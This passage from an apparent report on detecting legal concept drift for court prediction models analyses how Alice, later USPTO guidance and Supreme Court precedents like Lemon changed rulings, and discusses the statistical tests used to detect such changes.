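In the affected technologies, the rejection rate rose by about a third, while average abstractness rose by 0.00003, or roughly one four-hundredth of its standard deviation of about 0.012. Even with some 340,000 affected applications, chance would often produce a difference this large. Monitoring average abstractness would have given no reason to raise an alarm.

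The average abstractness score stayed flat partly because Toole and Pairolero selected applications that could not have been adapted to Alice. They treat the flat score as a sign that the selection worked. It is not evidence that the mix of applications on a live docket stays constant when the law changes.

Still, abstractness is a better feature to check than most, because it is related to the outcome. If an irrelevant feature, such as title length, had stayed constant, that would be little evidence that examiners were seeing the same kind of application. Across all technologies, an application one standard deviation more abstract than average was 0.58 percentage points more likely to receive an eligibility rejection. Alice added a further 1.7 points per standard deviation in the affected technologies.

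But abstractness is one number computed from a long document, and other features may have changed. Going by the published averages, affected technologies grew from about 32 to 34 percent of all first actions. A statistical test on a million applications would easily detect that growth, but the growth would have been the same if the Supreme Court had never taken the case. The pool of applications also aged. By December 2015, only about 45 percent of the office's first-action rejections concerned applications filed before Alice, and applications that have waited 18 months or more may not be typical.

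Toole and Pairolero did not run an out-of-distribution detector, so their study can't show how one would have behaved. Such a test could use the data from *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues, 2022), which collected 4.5 million applications from 2004 to 2018 as inventors submitted them. A researcher could fit a detector to applications that examiners judged before June 2014, then score applications filed before that date but judged after it. If the detector flagged the two groups at the same rate, that would be stronger evidence than a flat abstractness score.

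Suzgun and colleagues trained classifiers to predict acceptance from applications filed between 2011 and 2013, then tested them on earlier and later years. Accuracy usually fell with distance from the training years, and it fell faster in semiconductors and wireless communication than in medical diagnosis. They interpret this as a sign of changing standards for acceptance and suggest studying the effect of Alice in future work. New kinds of invention could equally explain the fall. The classifiers were also weak, since the best of their models for single technologies reached only about 64 percent accuracy on test sets where guessing would score 50 percent.

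### From the raw figures to 4.66 points

Rejections rose after Alice in both groups of technologies, so some of the rise in the affected group might have happened anyway. The office might have hired stricter examiners, for instance. Difference-in-differences is a method for removing such common influences. It uses the change in the unaffected group as an estimate of what would have happened to the affected group without the decision:

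(28.34 − 21.11) − (6.18 − 5.42) = 7.23 − 0.76 = 6.47 percentage points

The method depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the Alice decision. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. Toole and Pairolero estimated the gap between the groups month by month. The gap barely changed for about a year and a half before Alice, apart from small differences in September and October 2013. It widened sharply in July 2014, the month after the decision.

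Their main estimate of the effect is 4.66 points, which is smaller than the raw 6.47. It comes from a regression of roughly this form:

P(eligibility rejection) = β × (affected technology, after Alice) + technology + examiner + month + claim features

The regression gives each technology class, each examiner and each month its own baseline. It also adjusts for the number of independent claims in the application and the length of the shortest one. The coefficient β, 0.0466, is the extra rise in affected technologies after these adjustments.

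The raw figure is larger because it also includes the effects of changes in which applications were examined and who examined them. Suppose the affected group contained only two technologies, and examiners rejected 10 percent of applications in the first and 60 percent in the second, both before and after the decision. If the second technology's share of applications grew from 22 to 26 percent, the group's rejection rate would still rise by 2 points. Toole and Pairolero do not break down the 1.8 points that their controls removed, but shifts of this kind probably explain them. The raw difference therefore combines concept drift with some covariate shift, and the regression removes the part due to changes in technology, examiner and the measured features of the claims.

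The 4.66-point estimate may well understate Alice's effect on the applications it actually concerned. The comparison group includes the classes for software development and artificial intelligence, where examiners also had reason to apply the new test. The affected group includes drilling, elevators and radio antennas, because at least one patent in each had been challenged in court. Both groupings pull the estimate towards zero. The problem may be small for artificial intelligence, since Whalen and Zingg found that the frequency of Section 101 rejections in that class did not vary significantly over the years. When Toole and Pairolero started the data in 2011 and allowed the two groups to have different trends, the estimate rose to 5.96 points.

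In their summary, Toole and Pairolero say Alice increased the likelihood of an eligibility rejection by 31 percent over 18 months, in relative terms rather than percentage points. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Patent eligibility after Alice* (Frumkin, Pairolero and colleagues, 2024), says Alice reduced favourable eligibility decisions by 31 percent. Taken literally, that would be a far larger effect. About 79 percent of affected applications passed before Alice, so a 31 percent reduction would be a fall of about 24 percentage points, which the office's figures don't support.

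Toole and Pairolero repeated the monthly analysis for rejections based on novelty, obviousness and clarity, and none of the three rates changed abruptly in June 2014. This makes it harder to argue that examiners had become stricter in general. It also suggests that courts and agencies should record the legal ground of each human ruling as well as the result, because the ground indicates which rule has changed.

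### How an average can hide the change

Alice affected some examining units far more than others. *Decoding Patentable Subject Matter* (Chien and Wu, 2018) analysed 4.4 million office actions from 2008 to mid-2017. Only 11 percent of them contained an eligibility rejection under Section 101, so the transformation that patent lawyers were describing was not visible in the overall figures. In the units that examine business methods and related software, however, the share of office actions with such a rejection rose from 25 percent to 81 percent in the month after Alice. It stayed above 75 percent in almost every month until the data ended in early 2017.

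Across the whole office, the share rose only from 8 percent in February 2012 to 15 percent in early 2017. Someone monitoring only the office-wide rate would have missed that applicants in one field were suddenly being rejected most of the time. The hypothetical court in the previous section has the same problem with issue F, which makes up 4 percent of its docket.

Chien and Wu did not restrict their data to applications filed before Alice. But examiners take months to reach a new application, so almost all the applications they judged in July 2014 must have been filed before the decision. Redrafted applications therefore cannot explain the first month's jump, although they may have affected the later figures.

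A very small number of human rulings from the business-method units would have revealed the change. A supervisor who read 20 office actions a month from those units would have found about 5 eligibility rejections before Alice and about 16 after it. Reading 20 drawn at random from the whole office would have revealed almost nothing. The supervisor would have needed to know which units to sample, but could have worked this out from the judgment, since Alice was about a computerised financial scheme.

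Text models may make this targeting more precise. Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2022), in *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, used machine learning to estimate how exposed firms' existing patents were to Alice. Such estimates could direct human reviewers to the applications most at risk, but would not by themselves show how examiners were deciding those applications.

### Disagreement between examiners as a signal

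Besides rejecting more applications, examiners became less consistent with one another. For each technology class and half-year, Toole and Pairolero calculated the share of each examiner's first actions that contained an eligibility rejection, then took the variance of those shares across examiners. In affected technologies, the variance rose from 0.091 to 0.123, so the standard deviation rose from about 30 to 35 percentage points.

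The wording of the test is a plausible reason. According to the slides in UT Law CLE's *How did Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank Int'l impact patent examination?*, people can reasonably interpret the two-part rule in many ways, and the uncertainty grows as more people apply their own interpretation. One examiner might see a method of pricing insurance as an abstract idea carried out on a computer, while another might see a technical improvement.

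Disagreement is an attractive drift signal because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. A court needs only human rulings on comparable cases and a record of who made each one. The patent office is well suited to this. According to *The Patent Lottery* (Jang, Zidny and colleagues, 2026), it assigns applications to examiners effectively at random within a technology area, so lasting differences in their rejection rates mostly reflect the examiners themselves. Differences between judges would be much harder to interpret in a court where one judge hears all the difficult cases.

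One statistical weakness of the measure is that the variance of a set of rejection rates tends to increase as the average rate approaches 50 percent, because examiners have little room to differ when the average is close to zero. If the variance grew in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the average rate, the rise in p from 21 to 28 percent would by itself increase the variance from 0.091 to about 0.111, nearly two-thirds of the observed increase. This calculation is rough, because Toole and Pairolero computed the variance within each class before averaging. They also controlled for the variability of each examiner's own decisions, which should remove part of this effect, and still estimated a rise of 0.027 relative to other technologies. But a court that used variance as an alarm would need to check that it was not just measuring the average rejection rate.

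Small caseloads also make rejection rates look more scattered, because an examiner with two applications can only have a rate of 0, 50 or 100 percent. The pool of applications filed before Alice shrank every month, which would have increased the variance even if examiners had not changed their views. Toole and Pairolero controlled for the number of applications per examiner and, as a further check, dropped 2016, when the pool was smallest. The estimated effect fell by about a third, to 0.0185, but remained statistically significant.

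A more basic limitation is that variance responds to vague rules better than to clear ones. If a higher court clearly reverses the rule on issue F, judges who used to grant every F case will now deny every one. The variance is zero before and after because the judges always agree, but the share of F cases granted falls from 100 percent to zero, so that share is the figure to monitor for a clear reversal. With a new multi-factor test, individual judges might move in opposite directions while the overall rate hardly changes, and then the variance might be the only visible sign.

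Toole and Pairolero found that the increase in variance persisted through their data. Whalen and Zingg's uncertainty index, which averages the rates of rejection, abandonment and failure to win any claims, rose for artificial-intelligence applications after Alice but was falling again by 2016. These findings are compatible because the index measures how often applicants do badly, which can be high even when outcomes are predictable.

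Judges also differ over eligibility. *Patent Law 101*, an article, covers every Section 101 decision of the Federal Circuit (the appeal court for patents) up to 2023. Panels with a majority of strict judges were about twice as likely to find a patent ineligible as panels with a majority of lenient ones, after controlling for other case features. This disagreement can be measured because the court assigns judges to panels at random and hears enough cases on the same issue.

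Each application has only one examiner at a time, so nobody observes how several would have judged the same one. To approximate this, Jang and colleagues had a language model imitate 14 examiners with different settings for traits such as strictness and seniority. The simulated examiners judged 100 cases that had gone to appeal. With all settings neutral, 41.6 percent of decisions favoured the applicant, and raising only the strictness setting cut this to 8 percent. Simulations like this might help a court find cases on which reasonable people would differ. They cannot replace human rulings as a drift signal, because a fixed set of simulated examiners has the same weakness as the fixed ensembles in the previous section.

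### A reversal with no new ruling

The effects of Alice later largely disappeared, although the Supreme Court did not revisit the decision. In April 2018 the patent office sent its examiners a memorandum on eligibility, and in January 2019 it issued revised guidance. Toole and Pairolero studied both events with the same method, using only applications filed beforehand. The memorandum reduced the probability of an eligibility rejection in affected technologies by 1.57 percentage points and had no distinct effect on the variance between examiners. The 2019 guidance reduced the probability by 11.6 percentage points. A year after the guidance, the likelihood of a rejection had fallen by 25 percent and the variance by 44 percent. Many of these applications were still unpublished, so Toole and Pairolero could not control for abstractness or the features of the claims as they had for Alice.

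The variance rose after one change in the rule but fell after the 2019 guidance. An alarm that responded only to growing disagreement would have missed the guidance, so a court using this signal would have to watch for unusual changes in the variance in either direction.

Crouch (2026) writes in *Sixteen Years of §101* that the guidance added the question of whether a claim puts an abstract idea to practical use, narrowed the categories of abstract idea, and told examiners to stop relying on ad hoc comparisons with earlier court decisions. Crouch, a law professor, points out that Supreme Court precedent required none of these changes and that no ruling had changed the underlying law. For an examiner, the rules in force include the office's guidance, so a model given only statutes and judgments would have missed the largest fall in rejections in the period.

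One reason to be careful in applying the patent evidence to courts is that examiners work for an agency that trains them and gives them detailed instructions, so they can all change course within weeks. Judges receive no such instructions, and Crouch notes that the Federal Circuit has consistently held that it owes the agency's guidance no deference. A software patent that an examiner allows under the guidance can therefore still fail in court. The right answer for the same application may depend on whether the model is meant to predict the examiner's decision or the court's.

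### Sixteen years of rejections

Crouch assembled a much longer record, covering office actions from January 2010 to early 2026. It gives the monthly share of rejections in published applications that rest at least partly on Section 101. Crouch's software identified these rejections by searching the text for standard legal phrases, because the patent office's own coding was incomplete.

The series hardly moved after Mayo in 2012, jumped immediately after Alice in 2014, and fell steeply after the January 2019 guidance. The flat average after Mayo again obscures a change in one field. Chien and Wu found that in medical diagnostics, the field Mayo most affected, the eligibility rejection rate rose from 7 to 32 percent in the month after the decision and later reached 64 percent.

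The rejection rate began to climb slowly again from 2021, without any formal change in the guidance. Crouch checked whether applicants were filing more in technologies where eligibility is a problem, and found that any increase was too small to explain the trend. Crouch thinks the most likely cause is a change of leadership, from a director who was pushing the rejection rate down to one who favoured more extensive scrutiny. This is a guess about motives that the data cannot confirm. If Crouch is right, the rise is an example of concept drift that happened without any new legal text.

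Three weeks later, Crouch (2026), in *Revisiting Sixteen Years of §101 After a Data Correction*, reported two errors in the data. The software that converts scanned pages into text had been failing without warning on the longest office actions. The office's bulk dataset had also omitted many rejections, which Crouch then retrieved individually. The corrected series nearly matches the original until early 2019, but is higher after that, and the gap widens through 2024 and 2025.

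In the corrected series, the rejection rate had returned to about 15.5 percent by mid-2025, close to its peak before the 2019 guidance. The original figures had made the recovery look much smaller. The most recent decline, under two later heads of the office, is also larger than it first appeared, though still small compared with the rise before it. Crouch's main argument, that examiners follow the office's policy more closely than the Supreme Court's decisions, still holds after the correction. The check on the mix of technologies is somewhat less reliable because it used the uncorrected data.

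The errors affected some years more than others, so they altered the apparent trend as well as the level. A court that uses software to extract outcomes from its judgments could mistake a change in document format for a change in the law, or miss a real change. Checking a few judgments by hand each month, including the longest, would guard against this.

The slow rise is also hard to detect because the change from one month to the next is tiny, so a monitor that compares each month only with the previous one might never raise an alarm. Comparing each month with a fixed earlier period, such as 2020, would reveal the accumulated change.

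### When parts of one agency move separately

Applicants can appeal an examiner's rejection to a board of administrative judges within the patent office. John Squires became the office's director in September 2025 and spoke publicly in favour of broader patent eligibility. Borella and DeGroft (2026) report that the board upheld 88.3 percent of Section 101 rejections in the first three quarters of 2025 and 75.4 percent in the fourth.

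The board also lost staff in 2025, so the change might have come from new panels instead of a new approach. Crouch tested this by comparing each judge's earlier and later decisions. The judges' average rate of reversing examiners rose from 11.0 to 22.3 percent, slightly more than the change for the board as a whole. Because the same judges were deciding differently, turnover cannot be the main cause. Any court that records who decided each case can easily make this comparison.

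Examiners' decisions changed much less than the board's did in the same period. A model trained on examiners' decisions would therefore still have looked fairly accurate when tested on their new decisions, but noticeably less accurate when tested on appeals. Appeals are also an unrepresentative sample, because applicants choose which rejections to contest. An agency has to decide in advance whose rulings it will use to measure a model's accuracy.

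The law can also change without much effect on outcomes. In *LKQ v. GM*, the Federal Circuit replaced the test for whether a design is too obvious to patent. *After LKQ* (Crouch, 2026) examined 297 cases two years later and found that examiners had deleted the standard paragraphs about the old test but had not adopted the new one, and that the rejection rate had stayed flat. An alarm triggered by new legal text would have sent these applications to human reviewers even though examiners were rejecting about as many as before. That review might still be worthwhile, because examiners who ignore a binding decision are making legal errors that their rejection rate does not reveal.

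## Tests for a changed rule in Supreme Court votes

A binding precedent can have little visible effect on outcomes, as when examiners failed to adopt the new design-patent test. Political scientists have long debated whether the US Supreme Court's own precedents affect its later decisions, or whether the justices mostly vote according to their political views. One line of this research looks for changed rules in the justices' votes. The datasets are tiny compared with the patent office's, but unlike the office's records, they include several people's decisions on the same case.

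### Regimes as a claim about concept drift

Richards and Kritzer (2002), in *Jurisprudential Regimes in Supreme Court Decision Making*, proposed that law influences the justices through "jurisprudential regimes". A regime is a key precedent, or a set of related ones, that structures how the justices evaluate the elements of a case. It establishes which facts are relevant, or how strictly the justices should scrutinise a law, but it does not dictate the result, so liberal and conservative justices can still disagree under it.

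Their first candidate came from two free-speech decisions of 1972, *Chicago Police Department v. Mosley* and *Grayned v. Rockford*. Both centered on the distinction between laws that restrict speech because of its content and laws that apply regardless of content, such as a limit on noise near a school. If the theory is right, this distinction should affect the justices' votes differently after 1972.

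The theory is therefore a claim about concept drift. A new regime changes P(Y|X), where X is the set of facts that researchers record about a case and Y is a justice's vote. A test of the theory can in principle detect such a change because it uses the votes.

### The Chow test

Richards and Kritzer looked for regimes with a Chow test, which checks whether one set of coefficients fits two periods as well as two separate sets. For votes, the starting point is a logistic regression:

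log-odds of a vote to uphold the law = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_k x_k

Each x is a fact about the case or the justice, and each coefficient b measures how strongly that fact pushes the vote. A coefficient of 0.7, for instance, roughly doubles the odds of a vote to uphold. The analyst then adds terms that let the coefficients differ after the precedent, so that b₁ becomes b₁ + d₁, and fits the model again. The test statistic is

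χ² = 2 × (log-likelihood with the added terms − log-likelihood without them)

The log-likelihood measures how well a model fits the votes. Adding terms always improves the fit, even when the rule hasn't changed, so the analyst needs to know how much improvement chance would produce. If the rule hasn't changed and the votes are independent, adding six terms produces a likelihood-ratio statistic (twice the gain in log-likelihood) that averages about 6. It exceeds 12.6 only 5 percent of the time and 22.5 only 0.1 percent of the time.

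A Chow test can find changes that monitoring the overall share of laws the court upholds would miss. If one fact starts to favour a law and another stops favouring it, that share might hardly move.

### Lemon v. Kurtzman

The First Amendment's Establishment Clause restricts government support for religion. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a law complies with the clause only if it has a secular purpose, its main effect neither advances nor inhibits religion, and it does not entangle the government excessively with religion.

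In *Jurisprudential Regimes and Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, Kritzer and Richards (2003) tested whether Lemon created a regime. They extended political scientist Joseph Ignagni's dataset to cover 1947 to 2000, for a total of 73 cases, 88 Establishment Clause issues and 760 votes. Excluding the votes in Lemon itself left 123 votes from before the decision and 620 from after it. A positive coefficient means that the fact favours upholding the law or practice.

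| Fact | Before Lemon | After Lemon | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law requires government monitoring | +2.431 | −0.801 | Yes |
| Historical practice supports the law | +4.101 | +0.373 | Yes |
| Law concerns a general government service | +2.452 | −0.238 | Yes |
| Law is neutral between religions | +0.623 | +0.922 | No |
| Law lacks a secular purpose | −0.155 | −0.542 | No |
| Justice is more liberal | −0.440 | −1.102 | No |
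| Law gives aid to colleges | No cases | +0.382 | Not comparable |

The Chow test gave a chi-square of 35.287 on 6 degrees of freedom, one for each coefficient that exists in both periods. If the votes were independent and the rule had not changed, a result at least this large would occur about four times in a million.

The coefficient for government monitoring changed sign after Lemon. Before the decision, a monitoring requirement multiplied the odds of a vote to uphold by about 11, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 92 percent. Afterward, it cut the odds by more than half, which would lower a 50 percent chance to 31 percent. One possible explanation is that monitoring used to reassure the justices that public money was not paying for religion, but counted as entanglement under Lemon.

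The full set of coefficients can be used to predict votes on a whole case, such as one about a law that has a secular purpose and is neutral between religions, but has no historical support and provides no general government service. If the law requires monitoring, a justice in the middle of the ideological scale would uphold it with a probability of about 74 percent before Lemon and 48 percent afterwards. Without monitoring, the probability rises from about 20 to 67 percent. A model trained on the earlier votes would therefore predict more support for the monitored version, even though the justices were more likely to uphold the unmonitored version after Lemon.

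The rest of the table supports the theory less clearly. Kritzer and Richards treat secular purpose, neutrality and monitoring as the facts that reflect the three parts of the Lemon test. All three were significant after the decision, and only monitoring was significant before it. But the coefficients for purpose and neutrality did not change significantly. Neutrality was insignificant before Lemon largely because the small amount of data made its standard error about three times as large as afterward. A court comparing two models should test the change in each coefficient directly, since additional cases alone can make a fact significant.

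### The same seven justices

New justices could also explain the result, since many joined the court between 1947 and 2000. Kritzer and Richards therefore repeated the analysis with only the seven justices who decided cases both before and after Lemon. This left 72 votes from before Lemon and 170 from after.

The chi-square was 32.002, only slightly lower than before. The monitoring coefficient fell from +1.653, which was not statistically significant by itself, to −2.384, and the change was significant. The coefficient for historical practice also fell, from +3.038 to −0.846. These results make it unlikely that new justices alone explain the change.

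These results don't show that Lemon caused the shift. Among these seven justices, the coefficient on liberalism went from +0.973 to −4.142. The earlier estimate is imprecise, but the later one implies that conservatives were far more willing than liberals to uphold a law. The Lemon test doesn't require justices to vote along ideological lines. The justices may have drifted apart politically, or the later cases may have divided them more, so a significant Chow test can reflect something besides the new precedent.

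### The cases also changed

The data contain covariate shift as well as possible concept drift, because some of the cases after Lemon involved aid to colleges and none of the earlier ones did. Kritzer and Richards kept college aid in the model to control for this difference, even though its coefficient was not significant.

A relevant fact that the model omits, called hidden context, can make a change in the mix of cases look like a change in the rule. Suppose monitored programmes come in two kinds that the data do not distinguish. In both periods, the justices uphold 90 percent of the first kind, 20 percent of the second kind, and half of all unmonitored programmes. If nine-tenths of the monitored programmes are of the first kind before the precedent, the justices uphold 83 percent of monitored programmes, so monitoring appears to make a programme more likely to be upheld. If only one-tenth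 are of the first kind afterwards, they uphold 27 percent, and the coefficient on monitoring changes sign even though the rule has not changed.

The court also chooses which cases to hear. Kastellec and Lax (2008), in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, found in simulations that this choice alone can badly distort such coefficients (discussed in a later section). They also point out that some of the "facts" in this research are legal judgments, such as whether the police had probable cause for a search. These judgments might change with the doctrine, and then X would already include part of the new rule.

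### Why 743 votes are not 743 observations

Lax and Rader (2010), in *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making*, object that the standard test treats every vote as independent, although votes cluster by case and by annual term. Nine justices voting on one case respond to the same facts, arguments and lawyers. If the data omit an important feature of the case, that feature can push many of the votes in the same direction. Votes from the same term may also resemble one another, for instance because the same events influenced the justices.

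Other research on the court supports this objection. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2012), in *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, predicted each justice's vote from the other justices' votes in the same case. Their predictions were more accurate than those of legal experts and algorithms that used the content of the cases. Klock (2013), in *Cooperation and Division*, analysed votes from 1994 to 2005, when the same nine justices sat together, and found that the votes were far from statistically independent.

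Agreement among the justices is a problem for the Chow test only if it remains after the model has accounted for the facts and each justice's ideology. If the justices are all responding to a recorded fact, the model can explain their agreement. Predictions based on colleagues' votes outperformed algorithms that had information about the case, which suggests that a good deal of unexplained agreement does remain.

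A common formula shows how much this can matter. If each cluster contains m observations, and the unexplained parts of any two observations in a cluster have correlation ρ, then

effective number of observations = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The Lemon data contain about 8.6 votes per issue. If ρ were 0.1, the 743 votes would carry about as much information on the effect of a case fact as 420 independent ones, and if ρ were 0.3, about as much as 226. A rough but standard correction divides the chi-square by the same factor that reduces the effective number of votes. This lowers it from 35.287 to about 20 when ρ is 0.1, which is still strong evidence of a change, and to about 10.7 when ρ is 0.3, which is below the usual threshold of 12.6. These correlations are hypothetical, and clustering affects the ideology coefficient less than the others because ideology varies within a case.

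The evidence from the earlier period is weaker. Its 123 votes cover only about 14 issues, at 8.6 votes per issue, and Kritzer and Richards estimated the effects of five case facts from these votes. In three of the earlier cases, the court rejected challenges to Sunday closing laws, all in the same year. A large coefficient for the period may therefore depend on a few similar cases.

The number of votes depends on how researchers count them. When the court decided several appeals together, Ignagni counted the case once for each appeal, while Kritzer and Richards counted it only once. Ignagni's method would have increased their dataset from 760 votes to 1,056 without any additional decisions by the court. In a Chow test that assumed independence, the 296 extra votes would have counted as new evidence.

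### Shuffling cases instead of votes

Lax and Rader use a randomization test, which estimates from the data how large a difference chance can produce. An analyst can also allow for clustering by case.

1. Calculate the chi-square for the real dates.
2. Keep all the votes in each case together, but assign the cases at random to "before" and "after", with the same number of cases in each group as in reality.
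3. Fit the models again and record the new chi-square.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large as the real one.

If 20 percent of the shuffles gave a chi-square above 35, the real result would be unremarkable, even though its p-value in the standard tables is a few in a million. The analyst can also shuffle whole terms to allow for clustering by term.

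With this approach, Lax and Rader found little evidence that precedents affect voting. Their criticism of the standard test is convincing, but their result is weaker evidence that precedents have no effect. A valid test with only about 14 earlier issues would have low power and could easily miss a real change. Shuffling whole terms leaves even fewer units to compare.

### Requiring the change to match the doctrine

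In *Taking and testing jurisprudential regimes seriously*, Kritzer and Richards (2010) reply that the Chow test was only one part of their work. They had also compared the result for each precedent with the results for other possible dividing dates. If the statistic is just as large for dates on which nothing important happened, the precedent is probably not the cause.

Most importantly, they required the pattern of changes to fit the new doctrine. The monitoring result fits because Lemon made entanglement a reason to strike down a law, and the coefficient moved in that direction. In preliminary analyses of two other areas, they found statistically significant changes that did not fit the law, and they did not count these as regimes.

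This requirement is a safeguard, since random clustering has no tendency to move the right coefficient in the right direction. But it is somewhat flexible, because legal doctrine is complicated and a researcher who has already seen the coefficients may be able to find a doctrinal explanation for many patterns. The two rejected areas also somewhat support Lax and Rader, because they show that the Chow test can give significant results when there is no plausible regime.

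Kritzer and Richards then repeated their tests, allowing for clustering, and found support for some but not all of their original results. This is a substantial concession, but it leaves the theory with more support than Lax and Rader's conclusion does.

A court that monitors a model could make the doctrinal check stricter by writing down its predictions in advance. After a higher court issues a judgment, but before anyone looks at new rulings, a lawyer could record which facts should now matter more or less. Staff would then test only those changes. This would prevent after-the-fact explanations, and testing one or two predicted changes has more statistical power than testing every coefficient at once.

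### Estimating the date of the change

A Chow test also requires the analyst to choose the dividing date. The choice is not obvious for Lemon, because the court had already introduced the conditions on purpose and effect in school-prayer cases in 1962 and 1963, and had raised entanglement in a 1970 case about tax exemptions. Kritzer and Richards chose 1971 because Lemon first combined all three conditions and because legal casebooks treat it as the defining decision.

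The rule may also have changed more than once. Kritzer and Richards describe Ignagni's analyses of the court under Chief Justices Burger and Rehnquist, covering two periods that fall mostly after Lemon. Under Burger, the justices tended to side with the federal government's position in these cases, while in Rehnquist's first five years they tended to oppose it. Neutrality between religions mattered only in the first period. A Chow test that split the data between these two periods might therefore also have been significant.

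Testing many possible dates for a rule change and keeping the one with the strongest result makes false alarms more likely. If an analyst ran 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 percent. Tests at nearby dates share most of their data, so the actual chance would be lower, but still well above 5 percent.

In *Endogenous Jurisprudential Regimes*, Pang, Friedman and colleagues (2012) estimate when the changes happened rather than choosing a date. Their change-point model assumes that the votes pass through a series of states, each with its own coefficients. At each step, the model either stays in the current state or moves to the next. The analyst fits versions with different numbers of changes and uses Bayesian model comparison to find the one that best accounts for the votes without unnecessary changes.

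Pang and colleagues' results are consistent with regimes in Establishment Clause cases and administrative law, but they found little support for the proposed regimes in free speech and search-and-seizure cases. The Establishment Clause result lends support to Kritzer and Richards's theory because the method did not assume in advance where a change would be. The free-speech result is a difficulty for the theory, since Kritzer and Richards first proposed it for that area.

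According to the paper's *Supplementary Material*, the model's process can only move forwards, so if judges returned to an old rule, the model would have to treat it as a new one. The estimated parameters also do not include a separate effect for each case, so votes that share an unrecorded influence could still look like more evidence than they are. The model therefore handles the choice of a date better than it handles clustering.

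### Changes that are not sudden

In *The Nature of Legal Change on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Bartels and O'Geen (2015) compare the regime theory with two alternatives, gradual evolution and legal stability. They examine how differently the court treats the legal categories in free-expression cases within each period, and how its treatment of each category changes over time.

Suppose the court upholds content-neutral laws more often than content-based ones. If the gap between the two rates is 20 percentage points both before and after 1972, the category matters but the law has been stable. If the gap jumps from 5 points to 25 in one year, a regime is the better description. If it widens by a point each year, the law has evolved. Bartels and O'Geen found some evidence for each of these three accounts, using data that began earlier and ended later than in previous work. They argue that law can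 matter under any of them.

The Chow test can't easily distinguish a jump from a slow trend. If a gap grows steadily from 10 to 50 points over 40 years, it averages 20 points in the first half and 40 in the second. With enough cases, a test that divides the data in the middle will detect a difference, even though nothing unusual happened at that date. The distinction matters to a court deciding which old cases to remove from a model's training data. After a sudden change, the court can keep everything decided under the new rule and discard the older cases that the change affected, but after a gradual change, no date separates good training cases from bad ones.

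### Machine learning on the same votes

Logistic regression assumes that each fact changes the log-odds by a fixed amount, regardless of the other facts. A more flexible model could let monitoring matter only for aid to schools, for example. At a 2021 conference, Dahl and Hall presented work that re-evaluated the regime theory with machine-learning tools. Such tools reduce the risk that a poorly specified regression will make the rule appear to change when it hasn't, but a flexible model can easily overfit only 14 issues.

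Most machine-learning research on the Supreme Court has tried to predict votes instead of testing for regimes. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) presents a model that updates as new decisions arrive. It correctly predicted 71.9 percent of more than 240,000 votes and 70.2 percent of about 28,000 case outcomes. Such a model can adapt to a changed rule without identifying it, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether any particular precedent mattered.

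Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on 15 years of Supreme Court data and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model correctly predicted 74 percent of votes and 82 percent of cases, and it predicted cases better than crowds of human forecasters did. Stiglitz proposes using such predictions to study questions of legal theory. A researcher could test whether a precedent changed the rule by training a model on votes from before the precedent and measuring how much its accuracy falls afterwards. The researcher would need to repeat this for dates without an important precedent, since accuracy also falls when the justices or the mix of cases change. Clustering of votes within cases would also be a problem, because a term contains hundreds of votes but only a few dozen cases.

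### Counting rulings on an ordinary docket

Human rulings in a trial court or agency are also clustered. One official may decide hundreds of claims, and one law firm may file dozens with almost identical wording. A drift alarm that counts each ruling as independent will overstate the evidence of drift.

Suppose a court checks its model against 100 human rulings on an issue where judges usually grant half the claims, and the rate falls to 35 percent. If the rulings are independent, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the fall is three standard errors and good evidence of a change. Now suppose five judges made 20 rulings each, and the correlation between rulings by the same judge is 0.2. The 100 rulings are then equivalent to about 21 independent ones, the standard error is 11 points, and the fall could easily be chance. If 50 judges had made two rulings each, with the same correlation,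 the rulings would be equivalent to about 83 independent ones.

The court can learn more from the same number of rulings by spreading them across judges and types of claim. It can also compare each judge's rulings with that judge's earlier ones, as Crouch did for the patent appeal board. When staff test for a change, they can shuffle or resample whole groups of related rulings instead of individual ones.

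They would need to re-estimate the correlation from time to time. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo found that the justices' votes became less predictable from one another over the 50 years they studied, so the amount of information in nine votes changed. On an ordinary docket, the correlation might rise when officials receive common guidance and fall when they must interpret a vague new test on their own.

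Clustering matters less when a higher court reverses a rule completely. In the invented court from earlier, judges had always granted claims on issue F. If three judges in unrelated cases now deny them and cite the new judgment, staff hardly need a statistical test. But if one judge decides all 20 F cases that the detector flags, the 18 or so disagreements with the model might reflect only that judge's reading of the law. An alarm that updates after each ruling, like those in the next section, would count them as 18 separate warnings unless staff grouped them first.

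## Drift alarms that learn from decided cases

The tests on Supreme Court votes run on a finished archive, but a court that uses a model needs an alarm that updates with each ruling and signals soon after the law changes. *Detecting Change in Legal Concepts* (Rissland and Friedman, 1995) presents an early alarm of this kind and tests it on 55 US bankruptcy cases from 1980 to 1990.

### Fifty-five bankruptcy cases

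Chapter 13 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets people with a regular income keep their property while they repay some of their debts over several years. A judge can approve the repayment plan only if the debtor proposed it in good faith, which the code does not define. In the early 1980s, judges disagreed about whether a plan that repaid most creditors almost nothing could be in good faith. In *Estus* (1982), a federal appeals court listed factors for judges to weigh and declined to set a minimum payment.

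Rissland and Friedman described each case by 61 features and replayed the cases in date order. After each case they did three things:

1. They refitted a decision tree, which predicts the result by asking a series of questions about the case. The first question is called the root.
2. They scored how much the tree's structure had changed, giving more weight to changes near the root. A new first question affects every case, while a new question at the end of a branch may affect only one or two.
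3. They tested whether these scores had been rising over 12 cases. If so, the system signalled a change.

A decision tree should change less as cases accumulate under a stable rule. If its main questions start to change more, the new cases probably no longer fit the old pattern.

The system signalled at about cases 13 to 19, and Estus was case 17. This timing isn't clear evidence of success, because the test needs 12 cases and the start of that range is about as early as it could signal. A signal before case 17 also can't be a response to Estus, though it might reflect the disagreement among judges that led to it.

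Trees fitted to so few cases are unstable anyway. Even if all 61 features were coin flips, after eight cases there would be a 38 percent chance that at least one feature matched every result or was the opposite of every result. The tree could put that feature at the root and then have to replace it a few cases later.

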